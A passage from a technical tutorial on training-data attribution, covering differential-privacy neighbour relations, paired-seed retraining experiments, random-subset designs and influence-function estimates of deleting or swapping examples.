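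Efron–Stein uses average squared changes, whereas a related theorem by McDiarmid, which Bousquet and Elisseeff use for their main bounds, requires a limit on the largest change. If replacing example i can never change f by more than cᵢ, the probability that f exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/Σcᵢ²). For instance, if a developer fine-tunes on 1,000 examples and no swap can change the refusal rate by more than 0.1 percentage points, the chance that a random dataset gives a rate at least five points above the average is below 0.7 per cent. The 0.1-point limit is hard to establish because no experimenter can try every possible swap.

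### Three ways for private datasets to differ

Privacy researchers also work with the largest possible change, because a guarantee has to cover the most unusual person in the data. A training method is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set A of possible trained models,

P(model from D is in A) ≤ e^ε · P(model from D′ is in A) + δ.

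With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, no outcome is more than about 2.7 times as likely under one dataset as under the other, so someone who sees the model can't tell with much confidence which dataset produced it. The definition of neighbouring datasets determines what this protects.

The practical guide *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) lists three ways to define neighboring datasets in differential privacy: adding or removing one example, zeroing one out, or replacing one with any other. According to *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), researchers use the first when the size of the dataset is not public and the third when it is. This is because publishing the exact number of examples breaks a guarantee based on adding or removing an example, which changes that number, but reveals nothing under one based on replacement, which leaves it the same. The odd-and-even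 program illustrates the same difference, though here the size of the dataset may itself be secret.

Zeroing out an example is a compromise between replacing it and deleting it. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021) define neighbouring datasets this way in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*, replacing one example with a special null element whose gradient is always zero. They wanted a definition that means nearly the same as adding or removing an example but keeps n fixed. In a training run, this amounts to giving the example zero weight without changing the divisor.

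The choice between replacing an example and deleting one matters in DP-SGD, the standard method for training a neural network privately. DP-SGD clips each example's gradient, shortening any gradient longer than a chosen limit C to length C. It then adds up the clipped gradients in the batch and adds random noise to the sum. The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, which is the furthest that changing one example can move the sum. Without clipping, the sensitivity might be unbounded, because a single example could have an arbitrarily large gradient.

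Let g be the example's clipped gradient, which has length at most C. Removing the example or zeroing it out subtracts g from the sum of clipped gradients, so the sum changes by at most C. Replacing the example changes the sum by g′ − g, where g′ is the new example's clipped gradient. This change has length 2C if both gradients have length C and point in opposite directions. Ponomareva and colleagues give a one-dimensional version with numbers between −1 and 1, where removing a number changes the sum by at most 1, but replacing a −1 with a 1 changes it by 2.

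| Relation | Number of examples | Sensitivity of the clipped sum |
|---|---|---|
| Add or remove one | Changes by one | C |
| Zero out one | Stays the same | C |
| Replace one | Stays the same | 2C |

The bound of C for removal applies to the sum of the gradients. If the program divided that sum by the number of examples present, deleting one would again be a swap in effect, and could move the average by as much as 2C/B. Dividing by a fixed number avoids this.

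Replacement therefore needs twice as much noise as zeroing out for the same guarantee, as *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) also notes. Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, describe the guarantee with a number μ, where telling the two datasets apart is as hard as telling a draw from a bell curve centred on 0 from a draw from the same curve centred on μ. For a single noisy sum, μ is the sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of the noise. With noise of 2C, the same program with the same output has a μ of 0.5 for zeroing out and 1 for replacement, which is a weaker guarantee.

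A similar conversion works for ε and δ. Let D⊥ be the dataset with the example zeroed out. A guarantee for zeroing out limits the step from D to D⊥ and the step from D⊥ to D′, and applying the inequality twice gives

P(D) ≤ e^ε(e^ε P(D′) + δ) + δ = e^(2ε) P(D′) + (1 + e^ε)δ,

where P(D) is short for the probability that the model from D is in A. A guarantee with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ under zeroing out thus becomes one with ε = 2 and δ of about 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ under replacement. Someone who compares two published values of ε without checking the relation could prefer the weaker protection. Ponomareva and colleagues call a replace-one guarantee roughly "twice as strong" as the others at the same ε.

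How the program forms its batches complicates the comparison. In Poisson sampling, each example enters a batch independently with a fixed probability, so removing one doesn't change the others' chances. If batches have a fixed size, another example has to take its place, and *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (2024) observes that the effect then resembles a replacement. It also warns against assuming that privacy under the two schemes differs only by a small constant factor. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) compares Poisson sampling with shuffled and fixed-order batches, and uses zeroing out for all of them because a different relation for each would have made the comparison unfair.

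The relation also determines which attacks the guarantee covers. Adding or removing a record corresponds to an attacker trying to learn whether a patient's record was in the training data. If the attacker already knows the record was there and wants to learn the diagnosis in it, the relevant relation is replacement. *Beyond Membership* (2025) measured leakage using canaries, examples designed to leave a detectable trace in the model. The leakage could exceed the limit calculated for adding or removing an example, but it stayed close to the limit for replacement. This is good evidence that the factor of two matters in practice, though canaries are built to find the worst case, and an ordinary record may leak far less.

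### Random replacements and chosen ones

The factor of two describes the worst case, in which the two gradients point in opposite directions, rather than the effect of a typical swap. If the replacement is a close paraphrase, its gradient may be almost the same as the original's, and the swap will then change the model much less than a deletion would. A privacy guarantee covers every possible swap, including the one an experimenter has chosen, but it gives only an upper bound on the effect.

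The gap identity and the Efron–Stein inequality concern averages over both datasets and fresh draws from the source. An experimenter chooses a matched replacement or a minimal edit by looking at z, so it is not a fresh draw. The new training data are then no longer independent of z, and the second step of the gap proof fails. For the mean of ten numbers from a source with mean 0 and variance 1, replacing one number with a fresh draw raises the expected loss on the original number by 0.2, which is the generalisation gap. Replacing it with a near-copy raises that loss by almost nothing, and reversing its sign raises it by 0.4.

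The gap identity also covers only the loss on the replaced example. A developer who wants to know why a chatbot refuses questions about knives needs to measure how a training conversation affects its responses to other prompts, which the size of the generalisation gap doesn't show.

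## Running paired training runs and telling the effect from noise

To measure how a training example changed a model's answers on other prompts, an experimenter has to train at least two models and compare them. If the two have different seeds, chance alone can move a score by several points, far more than most single examples do. Experimenters therefore train the models in pairs, using the same seed and settings and changing only the intervention.

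### The procedure

1. Fix the seed, the order of the data and the slot each example takes in its batch. Both runs then start from the same parameters and see the same batches. Any other random element, such as dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training), has to be off or use the same random numbers in both runs.
2. Confirm that the runs are identical up to the intervention. The saved parameters should match bit for bit. Graphics processors often add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding, so the experimenter usually has to switch on a deterministic mode.
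3. Intervene in one run, and leave the later batches as they were.
4. Measure both runs at several later points. Choose the main one beforehand, because each extra test is another chance of a false alarm.
5. Repeat the whole pair with new seeds.
6. Subtract one run's result from the other's within each seed, and test whether the differences average to something other than zero.

The subtraction in step 6 helps if the two runs' results rise and fall together from seed to seed. If each result has a standard deviation of σ across seeds and the correlation between them is ρ, their difference has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)). This is 1.41σ with no correlation and 0.45σ with a correlation of 0.9, so the correlated runs need only a tenth as many seeds for the same precision. The usual test divides the average difference by its standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the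 n differences.

If training is deterministic, one pair of runs gives the exact effect for that seed. But almost any change to a batch introduces small differences that can grow over thousands of steps, so the gap between the two finished models may have little to do with what the example contained. Repeating the pair with different seeds shows which part of the gap recurs.

### One row of one batch

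Speck and Shepard followed this procedure in pretraining. For each of eight seeds, they trained four copies of GPT-2. They injected a different text into the training of three copies at step 200 and injected nothing into the fourth, the twin. They chose step 200 because the learning rate peaked there. The texts were the passage about Gizmo Harrington, supposedly a Beatles pianist, the one about Jimmie Nicol, who stood in for Ringo Starr as drummer in June 1964, and the string of random characters. Each of the 32 runs took about 9.8 hours.

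To check that the runs matched, the researchers computed a fingerprint of the parameters at step 199. The fingerprint was the same for all four runs of a seed and different for each of the eight seeds. They split the runs between two machines, and the fingerprints matched across both. The program also checked the injected text against a recorded fingerprint in every run, and no run had to restart after an interruption. Without these checks, a reader couldn't tell whether a difference came from the text or from a software fault.

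Speck and Shepard had matched the two prose passages on how far each would move the batch gradient, since a passage that moves it further might change the model more, whatever its subject. The passages moved the gradient by 0.010698 and 0.010683, a difference of 0.14 per cent. The directions were close but not identical, with a cosine of 0.945, where 1 means the same direction. The size of the initial gradient change therefore can't explain a later difference between the two runs, but the small difference in direction still could.

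Each passage filled 194 of the 1,024 tokens in its row, and the other 830 were the same in every injected run and for every seed. An injected run therefore differs from its twin in the whole row, but from another injected run only in the passage. If the Harrington run predicts the Harrington passage better than its twin does, the other 830 tokens could be the reason. Comparing the Harrington run with the Nicol run rules that out.

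At the end of training, one group of injected runs differed from their twins by 0.052 nats on a passage they had never seen. The difference had the same sign for all eight seeds and remained significant after a correction for nine tests. Speck and Shepard attribute it to drift that all the injected runs share. An experimenter who had compared injected runs only with their twins could easily have mistaken it for an effect of the passage.

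None of the 32 runs left the injected row's slot empty or gave it zero weight. The twins trained on an ordinary row of text in that slot, so the results give no leave-one-out effect for any text. Measuring one would require eight more runs, one per seed, with the row given zero weight at step 200, which would take about 79 hours. Comparing these runs with the twins would measure the effect of removing the ordinary row, and comparing them with the injected runs would measure the effect of adding the injected row.

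### What the eight seeds could detect

At step 200, the program computes each prose run's loss on the batch before it updates the parameters, when both runs still have the same parameters. Their losses therefore differ only because the two texts differ. The p-value for this difference was about two in a million. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.) The comparison has almost no noise, so even a trivial difference in wording would give a tiny p-value.

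The advantage that each group of runs had on its own passage fifty steps later was a real effect of training. The difference had the same sign in all eight seeds, which would happen less than one time in a hundred if there were no effect. By the final step, the test no longer detected the advantage for either passage.

The table gives their estimates and some arithmetic from the figures they published. The rows marked "calculated" are not in their paper.

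| | Harrington passage | Nicol passage |
|---|---|---|
| Effect at step 249 (nats) | 0.039 | 0.044 |
| Standard deviation across seeds at step 249 (calculated) | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| Effect at the final step | 0.0095 | −0.0093 |
| Standard deviation across seeds at the final step (calculated) | 0.022 | 0.069 |
| 95 per cent interval for the final effect (calculated) | −0.009 to 0.028 | −0.067 to 0.048 |
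| Smallest final effect detectable with eight seeds | 0.025 | 0.079 |

An effect is "detectable" if the test would find one of that size 80 per cent of the time at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The final interval for the Harrington passage lies well below the early effect, while the one for the Nicol passage still includes it.

The noise also grew. Between step 249 and the end, the standard deviation of the paired difference more than doubled for one passage and rose about sixfold for the other. At step 249, the two runs in a pair had produced nearly the same model, so subtraction removed most of the chance variation. By the end, the models had diverged and subtraction removed less of it. When an effect fades while the noise grows, measuring it soon takes many more pairs of runs.

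The number of seeds this would take follows from the published figures. The smallest detectable effect falls roughly with the square root of the number of seeds. Eight seeds could detect 0.025 nats at the end of training, so confirming the observed 0.0095 would take about

8 × (0.0249/0.0095)² ≈ 55 seeds.

This is arithmetic, not a result from the paper. It is also a little pessimistic, because a test on only eight seeds has to allow for a poor estimate of the noise, and that allowance shrinks as seeds are added. A fuller calculation uses

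n ≈ 7.85 × (s/δ)² + 2,

where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and δ is the effect to detect. It gives about 43 seeds. Each seed needs two runs, one per passage, so the cost would be roughly 850 hours for 43 seeds and 1,080 for 55. For the Nicol passage, confirming the observed −0.0093 would take about 430 seeds.

An experimenter planning a new study should first decide how large an effect would matter, rather than simply put the observed effect into this formula. The true final effect for the Harrington passage could be zero, or three times the estimate. Detecting an effect of about 0.02 nats, half the early effect, would take around 12 seeds if the noise stayed the same. For a developer, it may be enough to know that the final effect is smaller than that.

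Running more seeds would only provide evidence about these two passages. Speck and Shepard acknowledge that a claim about invented subjects in general would need more pairs of passages, and say that if they repeated the experiment, they would use the same budget for more pairs instead of more seeds.

### When the whole model is the measure

Speck and Shepard registered the loss barrier in advance as their outcome, and later added the loss on the injected passage as an exploratory measure. To compute the barrier, they averaged the parameters of an injected run and its twin in different proportions, measured each mixture's loss on unseen text, and recorded how far that loss rose above the straight line between the losses of the two models. A low barrier suggests that the two runs found closely related solutions.

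The average barrier between an injected run and its twin was 0.148, compared with 4.93 between twins with different seeds. The Harrington and Nicol barriers differed by 0.007, less than the smallest detectable difference of 0.032. Pairing these two barriers by seed barely helped, since the published standard deviations imply a correlation of only about 0.07 between them within a seed. An experimenter can check this correlation after a few seeds, and if it is near zero, there is little reason to match seeds for that comparison. Each barrier already compares a run with its own twin, though, and that pairing had already removed variation between seeds.

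The distance between the parameters gave a very different impression. By the end, the distance between an injected run and its twin was 44 per cent of the distance between two twins with different seeds. But the distances for the prose passages and the random characters were within 2 per cent of each other at every checkpoint. A large distance therefore showed that the runs had separated, but almost nothing about which text had caused the separation. Speck and Shepard conclude that parameter distance is a misleading measure of influence, and their random-character runs are good evidence for this. An experimenter can use such runs as a placebo, because any effect of a passage's meaning should be absent when the row contains gibberish.

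They also recorded the difference in training loss between each injected run and its twin on the same batch. For the Harrington passage, the gap fell from 0.0008 at the injection to less than 0.0001 ten steps later. It then grew to about 0.01 between steps 280 and 300, and fell back to 0.0014 by the end. The other two texts gave nearly the same curve. A researcher who stopped measuring at step 210 would have concluded that the runs were converging again, although the gap later grew more than a hundredfold.

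### Fifty deletions and fifty seeds

Li, Le and colleagues ran a deletion version of this experiment on a much smaller task, to test whether their attribution method could predict the results. Before computing any attribution scores, they drew 50 of the 1,024 training passages at random. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 models each missing a different one of the drawn passages, for 2,550 runs in total. They switched off dropout and used deterministic software. Within a seed, all 51 runs had the same starting parameters and the same batches apart from the missing passage. They measured the effect of a deletion as the average change in loss over the 50 seeds, computed separately for each of 487 test passages.

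For each test passage, they then ranked the 50 deletions by measured effect and compared the ranking with the one their method, *LoRIF*, had predicted. LoRIF's average rank correlation was 0.397 (95 per cent interval 0.385 to 0.408). An earlier method, LoGRA, reached 0.365 (0.353 to 0.377), and the two intervals don't overlap.

These intervals are too narrow because they account for the choice of test text but not for the choice of the 50 deleted passages or the 50 seeds. Li, Le and colleagues computed them by resampling only the 487 test passages. They also report no effect sizes, so readers can't tell how large a typical deletion effect was or how many of the 50 deletions had effects distinguishable from zero.

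A correlation of 0.4 between predicted and measured effects could mean that the method predicts poorly or that the measured effects are still noisy after 50 seeds. Even a perfect method can't reach 1 if the measured ranking is partly due to chance. To check for this, the experimenter can average the effects over 25 of the seeds and separately over the other 25, then correlate the two rankings. If they barely agree, no prediction could agree well with either. This check needs no new runs, and any study that ranks examples by retraining could report it.

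All 50 comparisons for a seed use the same model trained on all the data, so any luck in that run adds the same amount to all 50 measured effects. This changes their average but not their order. An experimenter who only wants to rank deletions could therefore leave out the full-data model and compare the deletion runs with each other. Finding out whether any of the effects differs from zero does require the full-data model, and its noise then affects all 50 answers.

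The two experiments differ too much to compare their sensitivity directly. In the deletion study, the model saw every passage three times in a run of 384 updates. In the pretraining study, the model saw the injected row once and then trained for more than 9,000 more steps.

### Why a single deletion run looks like noise

Several researchers have reported that attribution methods can't predict the result of leaving one example out. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, suggest that this result is itself often mostly noise. They trained small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits or 500 colour photographs, and gave each training image zero weight in turn. For each pairing of a training image with a test image, they tested whether the change in loss could be distinguished from the variation between training runs.

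For the digits, the average p-value was 0.33 when the starting parameters varied and 0.03 when only the order of the batches did. For the photographs, the values were 0.69 and 0.49. The starting parameters were the larger source of noise in both datasets, at least for these small networks. The p-values are hard to take literally, because a well-calibrated test would average about 0.5 even if no image had any effect, so 0.69 suggests a fault in the test. Nguyen and colleagues compared every model trained with an image to every model trained without it, which discards the pairing. They also counted the last five checkpoints of each run as separate samples, although these are far from independent.

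They recommend trusting attribution only for the rare pairs of images whose effect clearly exceeds the noise. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about the same problem. They treat a dataset as determining a distribution of models, from which each training run draws one. Deleting one example from a large dataset shifts that distribution very slightly. Comparing a single run with the example to a single run without it reveals almost nothing about the shift, but comparing averages over many runs of each kind can reveal it.

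*Distributional Training Data Attribution* reports a test on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete from eight measurements. Single examples were deleted, the network was retrained, and its outputs were compared with an attribution method's predictions. The correlation was close to zero with single runs, but it rose as more seeds were averaged and approached 0.9 with hundreds of seeds. The attribution method was the same throughout, so the low correlation for single runs was due to noise in the measurement. In their poster for the paper, Mlodozeniec and Reid write that earlier tests of leave-one-out prediction used too few samples.

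This experiment used unpaired seeds, so the full-data models and the deletion models had independent starting parameters and data orders. The agreement therefore can't have come from runs that followed the same path, and pairing isn't strictly necessary. Pairing reduces the number of seeds needed when paired runs stay similar, but makes little difference when they drift apart. The concrete network is tiny, however, and nobody can afford hundreds of pretraining runs of a large language model to measure the effect of deleting one document.

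The two papers differ mainly on how to use the facts. A researcher who wants to know how data affect models in general can reasonably average over hundreds of seeds and report a small but real shift. But a developer who asks why one deployed chatbot refused a question has only one model, and if an example's average effect is a hundredth of the variation between seeds, it explains very little about that refusal, however many runs have confirmed it. It is therefore worth reporting the effect both in its original units and as a fraction of the standard deviation between seeds.

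Comparing only average predictions can also miss an effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues fitted a simple curve to about thirty points and found that the deletion that moved the average prediction most was not the one that changed the distribution of predictions most. Deleting a neighbouring point moved the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. In larger tests, they removed random subsets, each a tenth of the training data, and ranked the removals separately by their effects on the average and the variance. The top 10 per cent of the two rankings had only 8 per cent of their removals in common for the concrete data and 11 per cent for handwritten digits.

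For the knife refusal, this would be a training example that makes half the runs refuse everything and the other half refuse nothing. The average refusal rate might stay the same while the developer's chance of a usable model halved. Plotting the result for every seed alongside the average difference would reveal this and requires no extra runs.

### Sharing runs between examples

Paired deletion takes many training runs when there are many examples, because each run tests only one. Random-subset designs use every run to help estimate the effect of every example. The experimenter draws many random subsets of the data, trains a model on each, and, for each example, compares the models whose subset contained it with those whose subset didn't.

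Using the same runs to estimate every example's effect can make the estimates much more precise. Suppose a developer has 1,000 examples and can do 10,000 runs. If each example gets ten separate runs, five with it and five without, the standard error of its effect is 0.63 times the standard deviation of a single run. If each run instead uses a random half of the data, about 5,000 runs contain any given example and 5,000 don't, so the standard error falls to 0.02 standard deviations, about 32 times smaller. The actual gain is usually less, because randomly including the other examples adds variation and the benefit of pairing is lost.

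A random-subset design also measures a different effect from leave-one-out, namely what an example adds, on average, to a random part of the dataset, where near-copies of it are often missing. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, count this as an advantage. They trained image classifiers on photographs that included images planted to make the model mislabel a test picture. Removing up to half the data at random had no effect on the model's confidence in the wrong label, so the leave-one-out effect of every image was close to zero. Yet models trained on very small subsets didn't make the error, which showed that the planted images had caused it.

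They therefore define the average marginal effect of an example z as

AME(z) = E[f(S ∪ {z}) − f(S)],

where S is a random subset without z. To draw S, they first pick an inclusion rate, usually 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent, and then include each example independently at that rate. This covers both small subsets, where an example may matter a great deal, and large ones, where others can stand in for it. If the inclusion rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100 per cent, the average marginal effect equals the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

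A regression then estimates all the effects together. In the simplest case, where the inclusion rate is one half, each run becomes a row of a table with +1 for every example present and −1 for every example absent, and the regression finds the coefficients that best predict the behaviour measure. Each example's coefficient is half the difference in that measure between the example's presence and absence. With several inclusion rates, Lin and colleagues rescale the entries, up to a constant, to 1/p for a present example and −1/(1 − p) for an absent one, where p is the rate. This gives each rate equal weight in the result.

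They also use a LASSO regression, which penalises coefficients and sets most of them to zero. If only k of N examples have any effect, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to k log N instead of N. This strong condition is plausible when someone has planted a few corrupted examples, but much less so for a general habit such as politeness, to which thousands of conversations may each contribute a little. In that case, the LASSO may assign zero to examples with small but real effects.

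Memorisation scores, which Feldman and Zhang estimated for image classifiers in 2020, use the same idea to measure an example's effect on itself. The score is the probability that a model labels an image correctly if it was trained on that image, minus the probability if it wasn't. A high score means that the model learned the label from that image and couldn't have learned it from the others. Because each model is trained on only some of the images, one collection of models gives a score for every image.

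How these designs draw their subsets determines whether they measure removal or replacement. If each example is included independently, as in the average marginal effect, subsets without z are one example smaller on average, so the comparison measures removal. If all subsets have the same size, a subset without z must contain another example in its place, so the comparison measures the average effect of replacing z with a random example from the rest of the data. Two studies can therefore both describe their results as the effect of including an example when one measured removal and the other measured replacement.

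### Random designs for swaps

These designs are easy to adapt to measure the effect of a particular replacement. Each example zᵢ gets a prepared replacement zᵢ′, such as the same prompt with another response. For each run, the program tosses a coin at every position in the dataset to choose the original or the replacement, so all runs have the same length. If the coins are fair, the effect of each swap is the average result of the runs with zᵢ minus the average result of the runs with zᵢ′.

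In this design, about half of the other examples are also replacements, so the experiment measures the average effect of a swap within a mixture of old and new data. This may differ from the effect in the original dataset. In the knife case, swapping one refusal for a helpful answer could matter less when half the other refusals have also been swapped. To stay closer to the original data, the experimenter can replace only a small share q of the examples in each run. The variance of an estimate is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), so replacing 10 per cent instead of half would take nearly three times as many runs for the same precision, if the noise in each run stayed the same.

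The average marginal effect also works for swaps if q takes several values, such as 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent. The regression stays the same, except that "present" becomes "original" and "absent" becomes "replacement". A memorisation score compares performance on zᵢ between models trained on zᵢ and models trained on zᵢ′. If each zᵢ′ is a fresh draw from the source and performance is measured by the loss, the average score over all the examples is again the generalisation gap. If zᵢ′ is an edited version of zᵢ, the score measures how much of the model's success on zᵢ depends on the detail that the edit changed.

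This kind of design could also test more passages, as Speck and Shepard wanted. An experimenter could prepare 50 pairs of passages instead of one and reserve 50 rows at different points in training. For each seed, the first run would use one randomly chosen passage from each pair, and the second run would use the other 50. Every pair would then be compared within the same seed, and eight seeds would take 16 runs, the same number that compared one pair before. The experimenter would have to measure each passage's own loss, because an effect on general behaviour would mix all 50 swaps together. The passages would also need to be on unrelated subjects, so that learning one didn't help the model with another.

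## Estimating the two effects without retraining

Even random-subset designs take thousands of training runs, which is too expensive for a large language model. An influence function needs only one trained model. It predicts how that model would change if one example had slightly more or less weight, and the same calculation estimates the effect of removing the example or swapping it for another.

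### From a small change in weight to a deletion

Suppose the trained parameters θ̂ minimise the average loss over n examples:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ).

Koh and Liang give one example z a small extra weight ε and calculate how the minimizer of R(θ) + εL(z, θ) changes. The new minimizer is θ_ε, and the change is Δ = θ_ε − θ̂.

1. At the new minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇R(θ_ε) + ε∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0.
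2. If Δ is small, ∇R(θ_ε) is close to ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how quickly the gradient changes in each direction (the curvature).
3. θ̂ was a minimum, so ∇R(θ̂) = 0. Write g for the gradient of the loss on z at θ̂, and ignore products of ε and Δ. This leaves HΔ + εg ≈ 0.
4. Therefore Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹g.

Every example has weight 1/n in the average, so deleting z means setting ε = −1/n, which moves the parameters by about H⁻¹g/n. To get the effect on the behaviour measure f, let ∇f be its gradient with respect to the parameters and let v = H⁻¹∇f. Then

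f(D∖z) − f(D) ≈ (1/n) v · g.

The vector v is the hardest part to compute, but it is the same for every training example. Koh and Liang find it without writing out H, by repeatedly multiplying H by a vector. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient. After that, each example needs only its own gradient and one dot product.

Koh and Liang tested the deletion estimate with a logistic regression trained on 55,000 handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest estimated effects on one misclassified test image and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones.

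### The same formula for a swap

For a swap, the experimenter moves weight ε from z to the replacement z′, whose gradient at θ̂ is g′. The same four steps give Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹(g′ − g), and moving the full weight of 1/n gives

f(D[z→z′]) − f(D) ≈ (1/n) v · (g − g′).

The replacement needn't resemble the original, because the formula gradually shifts weight from one example to the other and never has to change the text gradually. Koh and Liang point out that this makes the formula suitable for text, though they didn't test it on text. One line of their paper gives the change in parameters with the wrong sign, but a later formula in the same derivation is correct.

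The swap estimate is the deletion estimate for z minus the deletion estimate for z′. If every example gets the same replacement, the two estimates therefore rank the examples identically, although the effects measured by retraining may rank them differently. Averaging the swap estimate over every z′ in the training set gives the deletion estimate for z, because the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero at the minimum.

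In the earlier example with five numbers, the influence function is more accurate for replacement than for deletion. It estimated that deleting the 30 would give θ = 6, but the correct value is 5. At θ̂ = 10, the Hessian is 1, the gradient of the 30 is −20 and the gradient of a 5 is 5, so the estimated change in θ from replacing the 30 with a 5 is (−20 − 5)/5 = −5, which is exact. Deleting the 30 also removes its share of the curvature, so θ moves further than the formula predicts, whereas a swap leaves the total curvature unchanged. In a language model, the curvature differs from example to example, so neither estimate is exact, but replacing an example with a similar one should disturb the curvature less than deleting it.

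Koh and Liang also used a version of the swap formula to choose edits. They retrained only the top layer of an image classifier that told dogs from fish, using 1,800 images. For each of 591 test images that the model had classified correctly, they looked for an invisible change to a single training image that would reverse the prediction after retraining. They succeeded for 335, and by changing ten training images they could reverse all but one of the 591 predictions. This is good evidence that the formula can find swaps with large effects, at least when the retrained part of the model is convex, meaning that its loss has a single lowest point. It doesn't show how accurately the formula predicted the sizes of those effects. The experiment also shows that an edit can look small to a person and still be a large intervention. The pixels hardly changed, but the features that reached the top layer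 moved by about as much as the typical distance between an image and the centre of its class.

### What the formula tracks in a neural network

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, that the minimum is unique, and that the change is small enough for a linear approximation. A logistic regression with a penalty meets the first two conditions if it trains to convergence. Neural networks usually meet neither, because many parameter settings fit the data equally well and developers often stop training early. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that H can then have directions with zero or negative curvature, and the classical formula is undefined.

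Software gets around this by replacing H with G + λI. The Gauss–Newton matrix G approximates H but never has negative curvature, and the damping term λI adds a little curvature in every direction. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what the altered formula estimates. They call it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It gives the parameters θ that minimise

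(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²,

where θˢ is the finished model and Dᵢ measures how far the prediction on example i has moved from the finished model's prediction. With the usual losses, the first term amounts to training on the model's own predictions instead of the original labels. The PBRF therefore describes a finished model that someone pushes to do worse on z while holding its other predictions and its parameters close to where they were. Adding εL(z′, θ) turns it into the corresponding question for a swap, though Bae and colleagues tested only deletion.

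"If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?" attributes the difference between the formula and real retraining to five causes. Retraining begins from the original starting parameters, whereas the formula begins from the finished model. Damping keeps the parameters near their old values. If the original training stopped early, further training improves the model whether or not z is present. The last two causes are errors from the linear approximation and from solving for v only approximately. In all the paper's experiments, which ranged from regression to a small language model, the first three causes accounted for most of the difference.

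The table gives the rank correlations between the influence estimates for randomly chosen deletions and three references, for five image networks trained on handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from the original start | Further training from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
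| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining without an example. The last column supports this, although the PBRF was designed to be what the formula approximates, so a high correlation mainly confirms that the two ordinary errors are small. The first column is harder to interpret because it comes from only 20 retraining runs, each leaving out a different example, and with 20 points a correlation between about −0.44 and 0.44 is compatible with chance. Some of the disagreement may also come from noise in the retraining, so the experiment doesn't show how well the formula would predict an average over many seeds.

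The PBRF has since become a common target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts it for large language models, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) judges estimates against it rather than against a model trained on the reweighted data. Bae and colleagues argue that it serves many of the same purposes as retraining, such as finding mislabelled examples. But high accuracy against the PBRF doesn't show that an estimate will predict the result of retraining, which is what a developer who plans to drop an example and train again needs to know.

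### Following the training path

Unrolling estimates the effect of an intervention on the training run itself, step by step, so it doesn't need a minimum. Take plain gradient descent with learning rate η. If a swap changes the average gradient by dₜ at step t, the difference δ between the two runs follows approximately

δₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)δₜ − ηdₜ.

The first term carries the existing difference between the models forward through the training step, which shrinks it in directions where the curvature is positive. The second term is the new difference introduced by the swap. Applying this rule from the first step to the last gives the estimated difference between the finished models.

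If d and H stay the same throughout, the result after T steps in a direction with curvature μ is

δ = −d × [1 − (1 − ημ)ᵀ]/μ,

where the superscript T is a power. Replacing the 30 with 10 in the five-number model gives d = 4 and μ = 1. With η = 0.5, the formula predicts differences of −2 after one step, −3 after two and −4 in the limit, all of which are exact.

The same formula shows when unrolling and the influence function give different results. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, the factor that multiplies −d is 1.00 in a direction with curvature 1, which matches the influence function's 1/μ. In a nearly flat direction with curvature 0.001, unrolling gives 9.95 and the undamped influence function gives 1,000, because the influence function calculates the change after training has continued all the way to the distant minimum. Damping of 0.1 reduces the 1,000 to 9.9, so damping has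 much the same effect as limiting the length of training.

Unrolling can also account for when the model saw an example and what it learned afterwards, which the influence function ignores, but it needs models saved during training. SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and applies the formula above to each, using that segment's average learning rate and curvature. TracIn is simpler. At each saved model, it multiplies the gradients of z and of the test question and weights the product by the learning rate, then adds up the results without tracking how each change affects later training. Either method can estimate a swap if the user replaces the gradient of z with g′ − g. The estimate is still approximate because the gradients of z′ come from models that never trained on z′. Its accuracy also depends on whether the method uses the right rule for the optimiser.

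### Flipping a label

The earlier single-step comparison between removing an example and flipping its label also applies to the influence estimates. In logistic regression, the gradient of the loss on an example is (p − y)x, where x is the example's features, y is its label (0 or 1), and p is the trained model's probability for label 1.

If the label is 1 and p = 0.98, deletion removes a gradient of −0.02x, while flipping the label changes the gradient by x, regardless of p. The swap signal is therefore 50 times as large as the deletion signal. This ratio is the same for every behaviour measure, because both estimates multiply the gradient by the same v.

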